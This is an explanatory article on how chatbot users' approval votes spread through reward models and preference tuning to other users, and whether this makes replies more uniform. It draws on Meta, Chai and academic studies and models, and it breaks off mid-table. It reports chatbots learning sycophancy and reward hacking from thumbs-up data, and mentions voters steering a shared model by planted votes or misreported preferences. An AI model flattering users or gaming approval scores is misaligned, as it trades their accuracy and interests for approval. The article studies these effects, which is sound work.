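# How user approval spreads chatbot replies to other users, and whether it makes conversations more alike

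## How one user's approval changes what other users are told

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text so that it can continue a conversation. The company uses the same model, or a few versions of it, to answer everyone, and revises it from time to time, partly with data from users. When users tap a thumbs-up under replies, the company can collect these votes and change the chatbot so that it gives the kinds of replies they approved more often. Everyone who uses the chatbot afterwards gets the changed version, including people who have never voted.

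The tap is one example of an approval signal, meaning anything a user does that the company records as liking a reply, such as voting, giving a star rating or a heart, writing back, or not asking for another version. In the cross-user feedback loop, some users' approval changes the replies that other users get, and the company then collects approval of the changed replies. The loop probably matters most on companion platforms, apps whose chatbots act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Nobody can check a comforting message the way engineers can check a maths answer, so the developers of these apps rely heavily on users' reactions. The loop raises the questions of whether it makes conversations more alike, and whether it makes it easier for voters to steer chatbots and for chatbots to steer users.

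### From the tap to a stranger's screen

Suppose a user of a companion app tells a character about a bad day at work, gets a warm reply that includes a compliment, and approves of it. On Replika, users rate a message by pressing on it and choosing upvote or downvote, or by pressing longer and choosing "love", "funny", "offensive" or "meaningless". Meta has published an unusually full account of what can happen after a user rates a reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company took the chatbot behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions.

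The company's servers log the reply and the conversation before it. The full log is far too large to train on, so the engineers cut it down. They filter it for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicate prompts, limit each character to 3% of the conversations, and make sure that at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges. The resulting data set pools the warm reply with replies to thousands of other people.

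On this pool the engineers train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict how much a reply will be approved. Its input is the character's instructions, the conversation so far and one reply. Its output, for the thumbs-up signal, is a probability p that a user would tap. Each logged reply carries a label s, which is 1 if the user tapped and 0 if not, and training lowers the quantity

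−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

summed over the pool. An approved reply to which the model had given p = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it had given p = 0.9 adds only 0.1, so training pushes up the scores of replies that resemble approved ones. The voter's identity is not among the inputs. If one person likes compliments and another cannot stand them, the reward model has no way to keep the two apart except through what each has written, and its score settles somewhere between them.

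The engineers then take recent conversations from the log, have the chatbot write several candidate replies to each, score the candidates, and keep the best one if its score clears a threshold. They train the next version on the replies they kept, test it, and release it. A stranger who writes to a different character about a failed exam now gets a slightly warmer answer, because the training made that kind of reply more likely. This can happen without any of the first user's words being passed on.

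The thumbs-up has a minor role in Meta's process. The main score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' side-by-side comparisons of replies. Nie and colleagues kept only two signals from ordinary users, the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. In such a system, one vote among millions has almost no effect, and votes influence what other users are told only when many of them favour the same kind of reply. This depends on how the company pools and filters votes, however. In experiments by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), reported in *LLM Hypnosis*, a single ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and votes.

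### Ranking, best-of-N selection and preference tuning

The least invasive way to use predicted approval is to rank a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. In an early published example from Microsoft Research, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a family of ranking models called DialogRPT on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012. For the model that predicts votes, they used 40.7 million pairs of comments.

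The researchers could not use raw vote counts because a dull comment in a crowded thread can get more votes than a good one in a quiet thread. Early comments also get more votes than late ones, and a small share of threads gets most of the attention. So the researchers compared only replies to the same comment, written within an hour of each other, with a clear gap in votes between them. If a is the model's score for the reply with more votes and b is its score for the other, training lowers −log[eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ)]. This expression depends only on the difference a − b, so the score is useful mainly for ranking replies to the same message.

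On new pairs of replies, the vote model gave the higher score to the more popular reply 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Which reply ranks highest depends on which signal the engineers chose to predict. For the remark "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the vote model gave 0.17 to "Me too!", 0.35 to a question about how the technology works, and 0.61 to the offer of a free textbook. A sister model trained to predict how long the ensuing thread would run ranked the question highest.

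Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-updown*, the released version of the vote model, can re-rank an existing chatbot's candidate replies. Reddit approval partly predicts which machine-written replies people prefer. When Gao and colleagues had five judges each compare 1,000 pairs of these replies, a ranker that combined the Reddit signals matched the judges' choices on 63% of pairs. Adding a classifier for how human a reply looked raised that to 79%.

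In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N candidate replies at each turn of a live conversation, and the app sends the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose that 30% of the chatbot's candidate replies contain a compliment, and that the reward model always scores these above replies without one. The user gets a reply without a compliment only if all N candidates lack one. With N = 4 that happens with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the app sends a compliment 76% of the time. In general, if the reward model always prefers a style that has share p in the chatbot's own output, that style has share 1 − (1 − p)^N in what users receive.

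| Share in the chatbot's own output | Sent with N = 2 | Sent with N = 4 | Sent with N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 64% |
| 30% | 51% | 76% | 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits because they assume independent draws and a reward model that always scores the style higher. Real reward models are noisier, and a slight bias in their scores makes only a slight difference at small N. If N = 2 and the reward model scores the compliment higher in only 60% of the cases where just one candidate has it, the share rises from 30% to 34%, not to 51%.

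Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used best-of-N selection on BlenderBot, a Meta research chatbot, with a reward model choosing among 20 candidate replies. They trained the reward models on signals users give without rating a reply, such as whether they wrote back, how long their next message was, or whether they sent a joyful-sounding message of at least five words. The chatbot and the number of candidates stayed the same, so differences in the replies came from the signal. Selecting for whether users wrote back raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provocation draws an answer, while selecting for joy lowered it to 8.5%. Another language model labelled the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgement more than 90% of the time. Crowdworkers preferred the joy-selected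 replies to the original chatbot's by 9.5 percentage points but saw no improvement in those selected for whether users wrote back, which suggests that a longer chat isn't proof of a satisfied user. Pang and colleagues did not collect new signals from users talking to the filtered chatbot, so the experiment does not show how the changed replies would affect later feedback.

A best-of-N filter multiplies the computation needed for every reply, and its effect ends when the company switches it off. Preference tuning instead changes the chatbot's own parameters so that approved kinds of reply become more likely. In the simplest form, engineers run best-of-N selection in the laboratory and train the chatbot to imitate the selected replies. A style that once took four draws to appear can then appear in one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used N =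 4 in this way when they tuned a model on heart reactions to Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Other methods directly raise the probability of the better reply in a pair and lower that of the worse one. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, so the tuned chatbot may not reach 76%, but the next round of selection starts from whatever share it did reach.

### Loops that stay with one user

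Chatbots also respond to approval without being retrained. A user who writes "I love it when you talk like that" tends to get more of it for the rest of the conversation, because the earlier messages are part of the text that the model continues. The model's parameters don't change, and a new conversation starts without those messages. Some apps also store notes about a user and feed them into later sessions. This is personalisation, which fits replies to one person using that person's own history rather than everyone's pooled approval.

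In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) focus mainly on these private loops. They describe someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted, and who gets reassurance that fits what they already accept more closely with each session. They argue that memory may tighten the loop between user and assistant, but present this as a hypothesis for study, not a finding.

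One user's approval changes what other users are told only if it changes the shared model or the filter in front of it. Adaptation within a conversation and stored memory don't affect anyone else's replies by themselves. They may well make conversations less alike, since two chatbots that each adapt to their own user should give replies that differ more than before. A study showing that a chatbot echoes its user's opinions therefore doesn't yet show whether that user's approval affects the replies other users get.

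A habit from individual chats can enter the shared model without any user voting for it, because companies train on logged conversations. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, so that tuning could not reward emoji use, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to models copying the style of earlier turns, since the logged conversations used as training prompts already contained emojis.

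### Who votes, and what a vote leaves out

Little public evidence exists on who uses the feedback buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, half a year after its launch. Of these, 76.0% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 62.9% had said whether a regenerated reply was better or worse than the original, and 29.0% had written comments. Just over half of those who had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

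Those percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general. The researchers used social media, developer forums and a paid survey panel to recruit people who had given feedback, and they state that the sample does not represent any wider group. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The rate of feedback per message on a live product can be very low. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart.

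In the sample, daily users were more likely to vote than occasional ones, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the buttons, the most common reason was not knowing that they existed. People who try a chatbot, dislike it and leave cast no more votes, while an enthusiast who rates ten replies a day has all ten votes counted unless the company sets a limit. Cooper and Zafiroglu add that ChatGPT's users could not change a vote after sending it, even if they later discovered that the answer they had approved was false.

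The vote itself is a crude record of what the voter thought. Nie and colleagues list the distortions that they met:

- Users seldom reward a clarifying question and often reward the concrete answer that follows it, so a model trained on thumbs comes to favour wordy answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups gather at the end of conversations, among the thank-yous and good-nights, where flattery is common. Training on them encourages sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.
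- The ratio of approval to disapproval differs between activities, romantic role-play and image generation for example, and a reward model can score well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- A user in a good mood from earlier in the chat may approve whatever comes last.

For these reasons they judged the thumbs-up too open to reward hacking to be the direct target of tuning. Reward hacking means raising a measured score through behaviour that the score was not meant to reward. A missing rating is even harder to interpret, because the usual labelling gives a 0 both to replies the user disliked and to replies the user enjoyed but didn't rate.

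Users can rate only the replies they are shown. Under best-of-4 selection, users never see three of every four candidates, so they cannot approve them. If the reward model undervalues dry humour, the app sends less of it and fewer people can approve it. The next data set then holds less evidence to correct the mistake. Engineers cannot detect this problem from the votes alone, but they can counter it by sending some replies at random or by asking annotators about the discarded ones.

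### Homogenisation, manipulability and the links in the chain

Homogenisation means a fall in variety across a population. It can refer to the chatbot's replies or to what users themselves say and write, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Selection does not always cause homogenisation. In the compliment example, variety can be measured as the chance that two replies picked at random differ in whether they contain a compliment. When 30% of replies contain one, that chance is 42%. Best-of-2 selection raises the share of replies with a compliment to 51% and the chance to 50%, so variety increases. Best-of-4 selection lowers the chance to 36%, and best-of-20 lowers it to well under 1%. On this measure, mild selection for an uncommon style makes replies more varied, but strong selection makes them nearly uniform.

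Manipulability can refer to the chatbot or to its users. The chatbot's manipulability is how easily voters can change the shared model, whether through honest enthusiasm or a campaign of false votes. The users' manipulability is how easily the chatbot can influence their opinions, their purchases or the time they spend on the app. The loop could connect the two, since a group that changes the chatbot may influence other users through it. But either could be high while the other is low. For example, a chatbot that resists false votes could still be very good at steering people.

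The full claim, that users' approval makes conversations more alike and steering easier, needs evidence for each of these links:

1. **Approval changes the model.** Researchers must compare versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether engineers used the signal.
2. **The change reaches everyone.** The altered model or filter has to serve people who did not vote, in conversations unlike those that earned the votes. Separate regional versions or heavy personalisation would weaken this link.
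3. **Variety falls.** Someone has to measure replies, or users' own messages, before and after, and rule out other causes, such as different chatbots having learned from much the same text.
4. **Steering gets easier.** For the chatbot, this calls for trials with planted votes. For users, it calls for experiments that assign people at random to chatbots with and without the tuning and then check whether their views or choices moved.

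No published study appears to test all four links together. The last link also does not depend on the third, because tuning on approval could make a chatbot more persuasive without making its replies less varied.

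## What mathematical models predict about convergence

Mathematical models can help show whether repeatedly tuning a chatbot on user approval reduces variety. By making assumptions about what users like and how the company uses their votes, researchers can calculate how the chatbot will behave after many rounds of tuning. They have done such calculations for feedback loops that carry votes, beliefs, generated text and clicks. A result about one kind of loop does not necessarily hold for another.

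### One round of preference tuning and the rounds that follow

In preference tuning, engineers reward approval and, to limit reward hacking, penalise straying from the old model. They combine the reward and the penalty in one quantity and train the chatbot to make it as large as possible:

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

Here x is a possible reply to a message, p₀(x) is the old model's probability of giving that reply, p(x) is the new model's probability, and r(x) is the reply's approval score. The first sum is the average approval. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily the divergence counts against approval.

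To find the best p, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another. At the maximum no such move can help, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every reply. That gain is r(x) − β log[p(x)/p₀(x)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. One round of tuning therefore multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(approval/β) and rescales.

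As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of users approve only replies in style A and 40% approve only replies in style B. The chatbot starts by using each style half the time, and β is 0.1. The pooled approval score is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so one round of tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A's share rises from 50% to 88%. If the company then starts from the tuned model and collects the same votes again, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 again and A's share reaches 98%. The chance that two random replies differ in style falls from 50% to 21% after the first round and to less than 4% after the second.

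Average approval rises only a little as replies converge, from 50% to 58% and then to just under 60%, the most a single style can reach. The 60% of users who like A now almost always get a reply they approve of, while the other 40% get one about one time in fifty. Giving each group the style it likes would have brought average approval to 100%.

The size of the majority affects the speed of the drift but not its direction. With a split of 51 to 49, one round multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and A needs ten rounds to reach 88%. It still gets there, provided that each round starts from the last one and the votes don't change. A larger β also slows the drift. A fixed starting model stops it, because maximising the same quantity from the same starting point with the same votes gives the same answer every time. In the 60/40 example, A's share comes out as follows:

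| β | Any number of rounds, all measured from the original model | 2 rounds, each from the last | 5 rounds, each from the last | 10 rounds, each from the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |

When each round starts from the previous round's model, t rounds at a given β have the same effect as one round at β/t, so small changes in each round can add up to a large one. Fifteen rounds, the number of versions Meta described for its AI characters, would bring A to 95% even at β = 1.

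Something very similar happens without a reward model or an explicit penalty. Image generators such as Midjourney show four pictures for each request, users pick one to enlarge, and some of the picked images end up in later models' training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r), and the company trains the next generator only on the picks. As K grows, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), which is the tuning formula with β = 1. After t rounds, the result equals one round of tuning with β = 1/t. They prove that average approval rises to the highest level available at the start and that the variation in approval between outputs shrinks to zero.

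Outputs that tie for the highest score all survive, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start. If users reward warmth and don't care whether a warm reply is long or short, the model becomes uniformly warm, but its warm replies vary in length as much as they did before. How much variety disappears depends on how finely approval distinguishes between replies. A real reward model will rarely produce exact ties, and over many rounds even a tiny preference for one length would make replies of that length more common.

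Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing in data from the original model or from people in every round keeps the drift within bounds. In the 60/40 example, if half of each round's training data comes from the original model, B can't fall below 25%, because that half alone supplies 25%. Approval still rises above its starting level. Their experiments used simple artificial data and small photographs, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly a chatbot would drift.

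### What pooling does to minority tastes

The minority does badly in the 60/40 example because the company adds up votes without knowing they come from two groups. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as who voted or what standard they had in mind.

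A reward model trained in the usual way on comparisons between pairs of replies provably ranks the replies by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another reply. This rule can pick a different winner from majority rule. Suppose that 55% of users rank three replies A, C, B, and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A majority of 55% prefers A to each of the others, so A's Borda count is 55%. But 45% of users prefer C to A and everyone prefers C to B, so C's Borda count is 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores C, which nobody ranks last, above A, which most users rank first. This may help to explain why chatbots tuned on pooled comparisons can seem bland.

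Under such a rule, people can also gain by voting dishonestly. If all of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer B to C, C's average drops to 45% and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport follows from their theorem. It makes the shared chatbot easier for voters to steer, though the researchers did not test whether anyone misreports in practice.

Comparisons also leave out how much a reply matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose one point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning it raises usefulness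 by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer replies that leave it out, so tuning on comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less. A reward model trained on numerical usefulness scores instead would recover the average and favour replies that mention the grant. A thumbs-up can't do this, because it counts the same whether a reply was pleasant or changed someone's plans. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone.

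The average isn't obviously the right target, since it gives extra influence to people with extreme feelings, and the paper acknowledges that catering to them could be dangerous. Engineers can at least detect when a pool of ratings contains conflicting standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ratings, but just 53% when it was trained on both. A drop like this suggests that the score is averaging over a disagreement, but it doesn't show which users are on which side.

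Minority tastes can survive if the company does not average all the groups' tastes together. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) changed one step of the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied. Each time the company keeps an output, it chooses by the taste of a single group, which is picked at random with fixed probabilities. With many candidates and clearly distinct tastes, the model's outputs settle near the groups' shares, which in the 60/40 example would mean about 60% A and 40% B.

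The long-run mix of styles depends heavily on how many candidates users see. Suppose users always pick their own style when they can, and the company trains the next model on exactly what they picked. In the 60/40 example, A's long-run share is then 60% when users see 20 candidates, 68% when they see four, and 80% when they see three. With two candidates, A eventually takes over completely, even though each user picks according to their own taste, because a user who likes B but sees two replies in style A has to pick one of them. This happens more often as A spreads. The theorem applies to large pools of candidates, so it offers little reassurance about apps that ask users to choose between two replies.

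Overlap between tastes weakens the result further. Falahati and colleagues define leakage as the extent to which choosing by one group's taste also favours the other group's preferred outputs. If leakage is 0.1 in both directions, A's long-run share lies between 56% and 67%. Once it reaches 0.4 among the people who prefer B, meaning they also like A fairly well, the theorem no longer guarantees that B survives. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) treats differences between users as individual fluctuations instead of separate groups, and under that assumption the model again converges on the outputs that maximise one overall quantity. In these models, disagreement between users protects a minority taste only if the procedure lets that taste decide some of the picks.

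Meta trained its reward model on pooled data, so its process resembles the 60/40 calculation more than the version by Falahati and colleagues. A company could switch to their version by training separate reward models for different groups and using them in turn, but it would first need to identify those groups.

### When beliefs circulate

In all of these calculations, users' tastes stay the same. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, let users learn from the chatbot while it learns from them. In their model, one chatbot and N − 1 users exchange beliefs about the value of the same unknown number. Each user repeatedly takes private, noisy measurements of the number and holds an estimate with a certain confidence. At every step, the users send their current estimates to the chatbot, which combines them and sends the result back. Each user then merges that result with their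 own measurements.

A trust matrix records how much weight everyone gives to everyone else. Each entry is the factor by which the row's owner multiplies the confidence that the column's owner reports. For a chatbot with three users it looks like this:

| | Chatbot | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| **User 1** | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **User 2** | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
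| **User 3** | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ1 is the weight that each user's belief has in the chatbot's update, and λ2 is the weight that users give to the chatbot. The zeros between users mean that they don't talk to each other.

The problem comes from double counting. The chatbot's answer already contains the user's own earlier estimate, but the user treats it as independent evidence and becomes more confident. The user then reports this higher confidence to the chatbot, which passes it on to everyone. Each trip from users to chatbot and back multiplies the confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2, where N is the number of users and λ1 and λ2 are the two weights. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.25, so one unit of real evidence comes back as 0.25, then 0.06, and the total never exceeds 1.33. With both weights at 0.2, the multiplier is about 4, and one unit comes back as roughly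 4, then 16, then 64.

Real evidence accumulates at a steady pace, so it can't keep up with exponential growth, and later measurements can't correct the random errors in the first few. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and that everyone settles on a false value if it is greater. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for users' private estimates, which would reach the truth anyway, but its proof concerns the combined estimates.) When they ran the equations 15 times with the product at 0.9, the groups approached the true value. At 1.1, every group became confident of a wrong value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1.

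The threshold falls as N grows only if λ1 stays the same as more people join. If the chatbot gives its users a fixed total weight of 1, then λ1 = 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ2 > 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large N. Whether real chatbots meet it depends on how each user's influence shrinks as the number of users grows, which the model does not determine.

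The most important assumption is that users take the chatbot for an independent source. If they knew how much of its answer was an echo and discounted it accordingly, there would be no double counting to amplify. Qiu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see chatbots as objective third parties, which is plausible for someone who asks a factual question and doesn't know how the company trains its model. It is less clear for companion platforms, where people who talk to a character every evening may well know that it tends to agree with them. Some of them presumably discount its agreement, while others may trust it more because they feel close to it. The weight λ2 could differ a lot between these two groups, so applying the theorem would require an average over both.

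The theorem also has limited relevance to homogenisation. Because everyone is measuring the same number, beliefs converge on both sides of the threshold, which only determines whether people agree on the truth or on an error. Most of what people discuss with a companion has no true value that better measurements would reveal. A vote also carries much less information than a belief, since someone who taps a heart under a kind message reports neither an estimate nor their confidence in it. Chatbots also learn from sources that don't depend on their users, and people sometimes check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues list both as forces that work against lock-in.

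They ran a simulation with 100 agents to see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language. Each agent was a copy of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, told to play a person who holds an opinion. The topics came from four posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. One post asked whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, should be remembered as a failure to her own ideals because she did not step down when she was ill. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that drew its views from the group's statements, and then updated their own opinions. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions that were initially balanced around 0.5 ended at around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

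The prompts explain at least part of this. They told agents that the authority was an expert on the topic, which builds in the trust that the theorem requires. They also told agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex, so it isn't surprising that moderate opinions disappeared. The agents received no new evidence, and since they all ran on one language model, they may have drifted towards an answer that this model tends to give anyway. The simulation shows that verbal opinions can converge when they circulate through a trusted source, but the extreme opinions the agents ended with are weak evidence about people. Qiu and colleagues, who also searched real ChatGPT logs for a loss of diversity, call for more realistic simulations and for experiments with human participants.

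### When text or clicks circulate

Users can make a chatbot's output more uniform without voting or changing their minds. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this in a setting where generated text circulates. Each user, such as a journalist writing an article, has a preference represented as a point on a line, such as a political leaning. Without instructions, the chatbot produces text that matches the population's average preference. The user can accept that text, put effort into explaining what they want, or write the article alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort. People close to the average accept the default, more unusual people explain what they want, and the most unusual work alone. People with moderately unusual preferences end up with work furthest from what they wanted, because the default is just good enough that correcting it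 isn't worth the effort.

The next version of the chatbot then learns from everyone's finished work, which is already closer to the average than their preferences are. A company that treats not asking for another reply as approval would count everyone who accepted the default as satisfied.

The long-run outcome depends on the users with the most unusual preferences. Castro and colleagues first assume that everyone has to use the chatbot. If preferences lie within fixed limits and are spread evenly on both sides of the average, all output collapses to a single point after a finite number of rounds. As the training data narrow, the chatbot responds less to any given instruction, so explaining an unusual preference takes more and more effort. Because the benefit of explaining is limited, even users with the most extreme preferences eventually stop. If there is no limit to how extreme preferences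 can be, total collapse never happens in a finite number of rounds, although variety may still shrink towards zero. If extreme preferences are common enough to make the variance infinite, it stays infinite.

Any real population is finite and has a most unusual member, so the cases without limits can't be literally true, but they help show who keeps the output varied. In one simulation that began with a variance of 1, Castro and colleagues added human-made data in every round. The variance settled at 0.57 when 1% of the data came from people with the most extreme preferences, but at only 0.05 when 50% came from people around the average. A company that filters out odd conversations before training, or limits its data to popular characters, may therefore lose more variety than one would expect from the small number of examples it discards.

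Being able to work without the chatbot keeps variety above a fixed minimum. When the output becomes too uniform, unusual users leave and write for themselves, their work enters the next round of training data, and variety recovers. In the simulations, variety fell and recovered in cycles. The mechanism assumes that the company can still train on what these people write, which makes sense for articles on the web but hardly for a companion platform. Someone who deletes a companion app because its characters all sound the same adds no more conversations or votes to the data, so leaving would remove unusual tastes from it and speed up convergence.

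Recommendation systems provide an older comparison. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes who chose from a catalogue that grew by ten items at every step. The system recorded what users chose, retrained on those choices, and changed what it put at the top of their lists. The researchers compared six systems: one that ranked items by popularity, three that adapted to the individual user, one that recommended at random, and an ideal one that used everybody's true tastes. They measured how far the items that two users had chosen overlapped, and subtracted the overlap that the ideal system would have produced, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

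In Chaney and colleagues' simulations of recommendation systems, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level when a system was trained only once. When systems were retrained at every step, all except the random one made choices more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without making users better off. Ranking by popularity increased similarity the most across the whole community. The users who got the least value from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues report that reweighting the data reduced the problem in a preliminary test.

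The comparison with chatbots is useful but imperfect, because preference tuning changes which replies a chatbot tends to produce. In the simulation, new items kept arriving regardless of what users clicked, and unpopular items stayed in the catalogue for anyone who looked for them. If a chatbot has nearly stopped producing dry humour, a user can't scroll down to find it. That could make convergence stronger in chatbots, although users can ask for dry humour outright, which the simulated users couldn't do.

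| Model | What circulates | What can become more alike | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues | Users' picks, by one pooled taste | The model's outputs | Adding original or human data each round |
| Falahati and colleagues | Users' picks, by one group's taste at a time | Outputs outside the groups' favourites disappear | Distinct tastes and many candidates |
| Qiu and colleagues | Beliefs | Users' and the chatbot's estimates | Low trust and outside evidence |
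| Castro and colleagues | Generated text | Users' finished work | Unusual users and work without the chatbot |
| Chaney and colleagues | Clicks | Users' choices from a catalogue | Reweighting the data |

The two models in which users' picks circulate are closest to the cross-user feedback loop, because approval directly changes the replies that other users get. In both, users' preferences stay the same regardless of the replies they see. If people instead come to prefer the style they see most often, a 60% majority could grow from round to round, and the drift in the 60/40 example would speed up.

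### Personalisation as a remedy

Personalisation seems to be an easy solution to the 60/40 example. The minority style loses because one score has to serve everybody. If the chatbot had the hidden context, which is the style each person likes, it could give everyone a reply they approve of, and the two styles would survive in proportion to their supporters.

Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their theorem partly supports this, because it applies to any number of agents, including one user and one chatbot. For such a pair, however, the threshold becomes λ1λ2 > 1, which is much harder to reach than with 100 users. If the user gives the chatbot's view half the weight of their own, the chatbot would have to treat the user's belief as more than twice as reliable as the user claims. A companion chatbot that adapts eagerly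 to a user who trusts it completely might reach that point, but an ordinary assistant with some memory may not.

The tuning formula supports the objection more directly, because the same arithmetic applies to one person's changing moods. Suppose someone approves a joking reply on 60% of occasions and a serious one on 40%. If the company tunes a private version of the chatbot on this person's votes, with β = 0.1 and a moving starting point, the share of jokes goes from 50% to 88% to 98%, just as it did for the two groups. The chatbot then almost always jokes, even when this person wants a serious reply. Replies may be as varied as ever across the population, because someone else's version has come to favour serious replies just as strongly. Personalisation can therefore prevent homogenisation between users while reducing the variety that each of them gets.

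People also vote far too rarely for a system to learn their individual tastes from their votes alone. At the rate of hearts on Meta AI, a person who reads a thousand replies gives roughly one vote on average. Any system that personalises on approval has to fill the gap with the votes of people who seem similar. The recommenders that Chaney and colleagues simulated worked in much this way. Matrix factorisation, for example, represents each user as a short list of numbers estimated from everyone's clicks. It gave different people different recommendations but still made their choices more alike than their tastes justified, because a short list can't represent everything particular about a person.

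Users can avoid much of this convergence by stating what they want instead of leaving the company to infer it from taps. In the model by Castro and colleagues, custom instructions and similar tools make it easier to explain a preference, so more people do so. They prove that variety can recover completely if explaining becomes easier fast enough from one version to the next. But this improvement can be too slow. If preferences lie within limits and the chatbot has already learned to produce only the average, instructions no longer affect its replies, so making them easier to give doesn't help.

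## Live tests on a companion app and a general assistant

The calculations so far assume that when a company acts on approval, the replies other users get change by a meaningful amount. Two companies have published live A/B tests of this, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs a companion app, tested reward models that chose among its chatbot's candidate replies. In 2025 Meta reported the results of tuning its general assistant on users' heart reactions.

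### Thirty days with Chai's reward models

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai's tests. They used a version of GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, that had been trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland. The data set held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. A chat with ten replies appears in it ten times, cut off after each reply in turn, each time with a record of what the user did next.

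The researchers turned that record into three kinds of label for training reward models:

- For continuation, a reply counts as a success if the user went on writing. In the simplest version only the last reply of a chat is a failure, and in a later version the last two are.
- For retries, a reply is a failure if the user asked for another version of it.
- For star ratings, a reply is a success if the user gave it at least a certain number of stars out of four.

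The app used these reward models for best-of-4 selection, while a control group talked to the same chatbot without the filter. Most tests lasted about twelve hours and measured average conversation length. For a longer test, the company gave each version to at least 10,000 new users and counted how many were still active thirty days later. These users had no earlier conversations on the app for a reward model to learn from, so the filter chose replies for them using other people's reactions.

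| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
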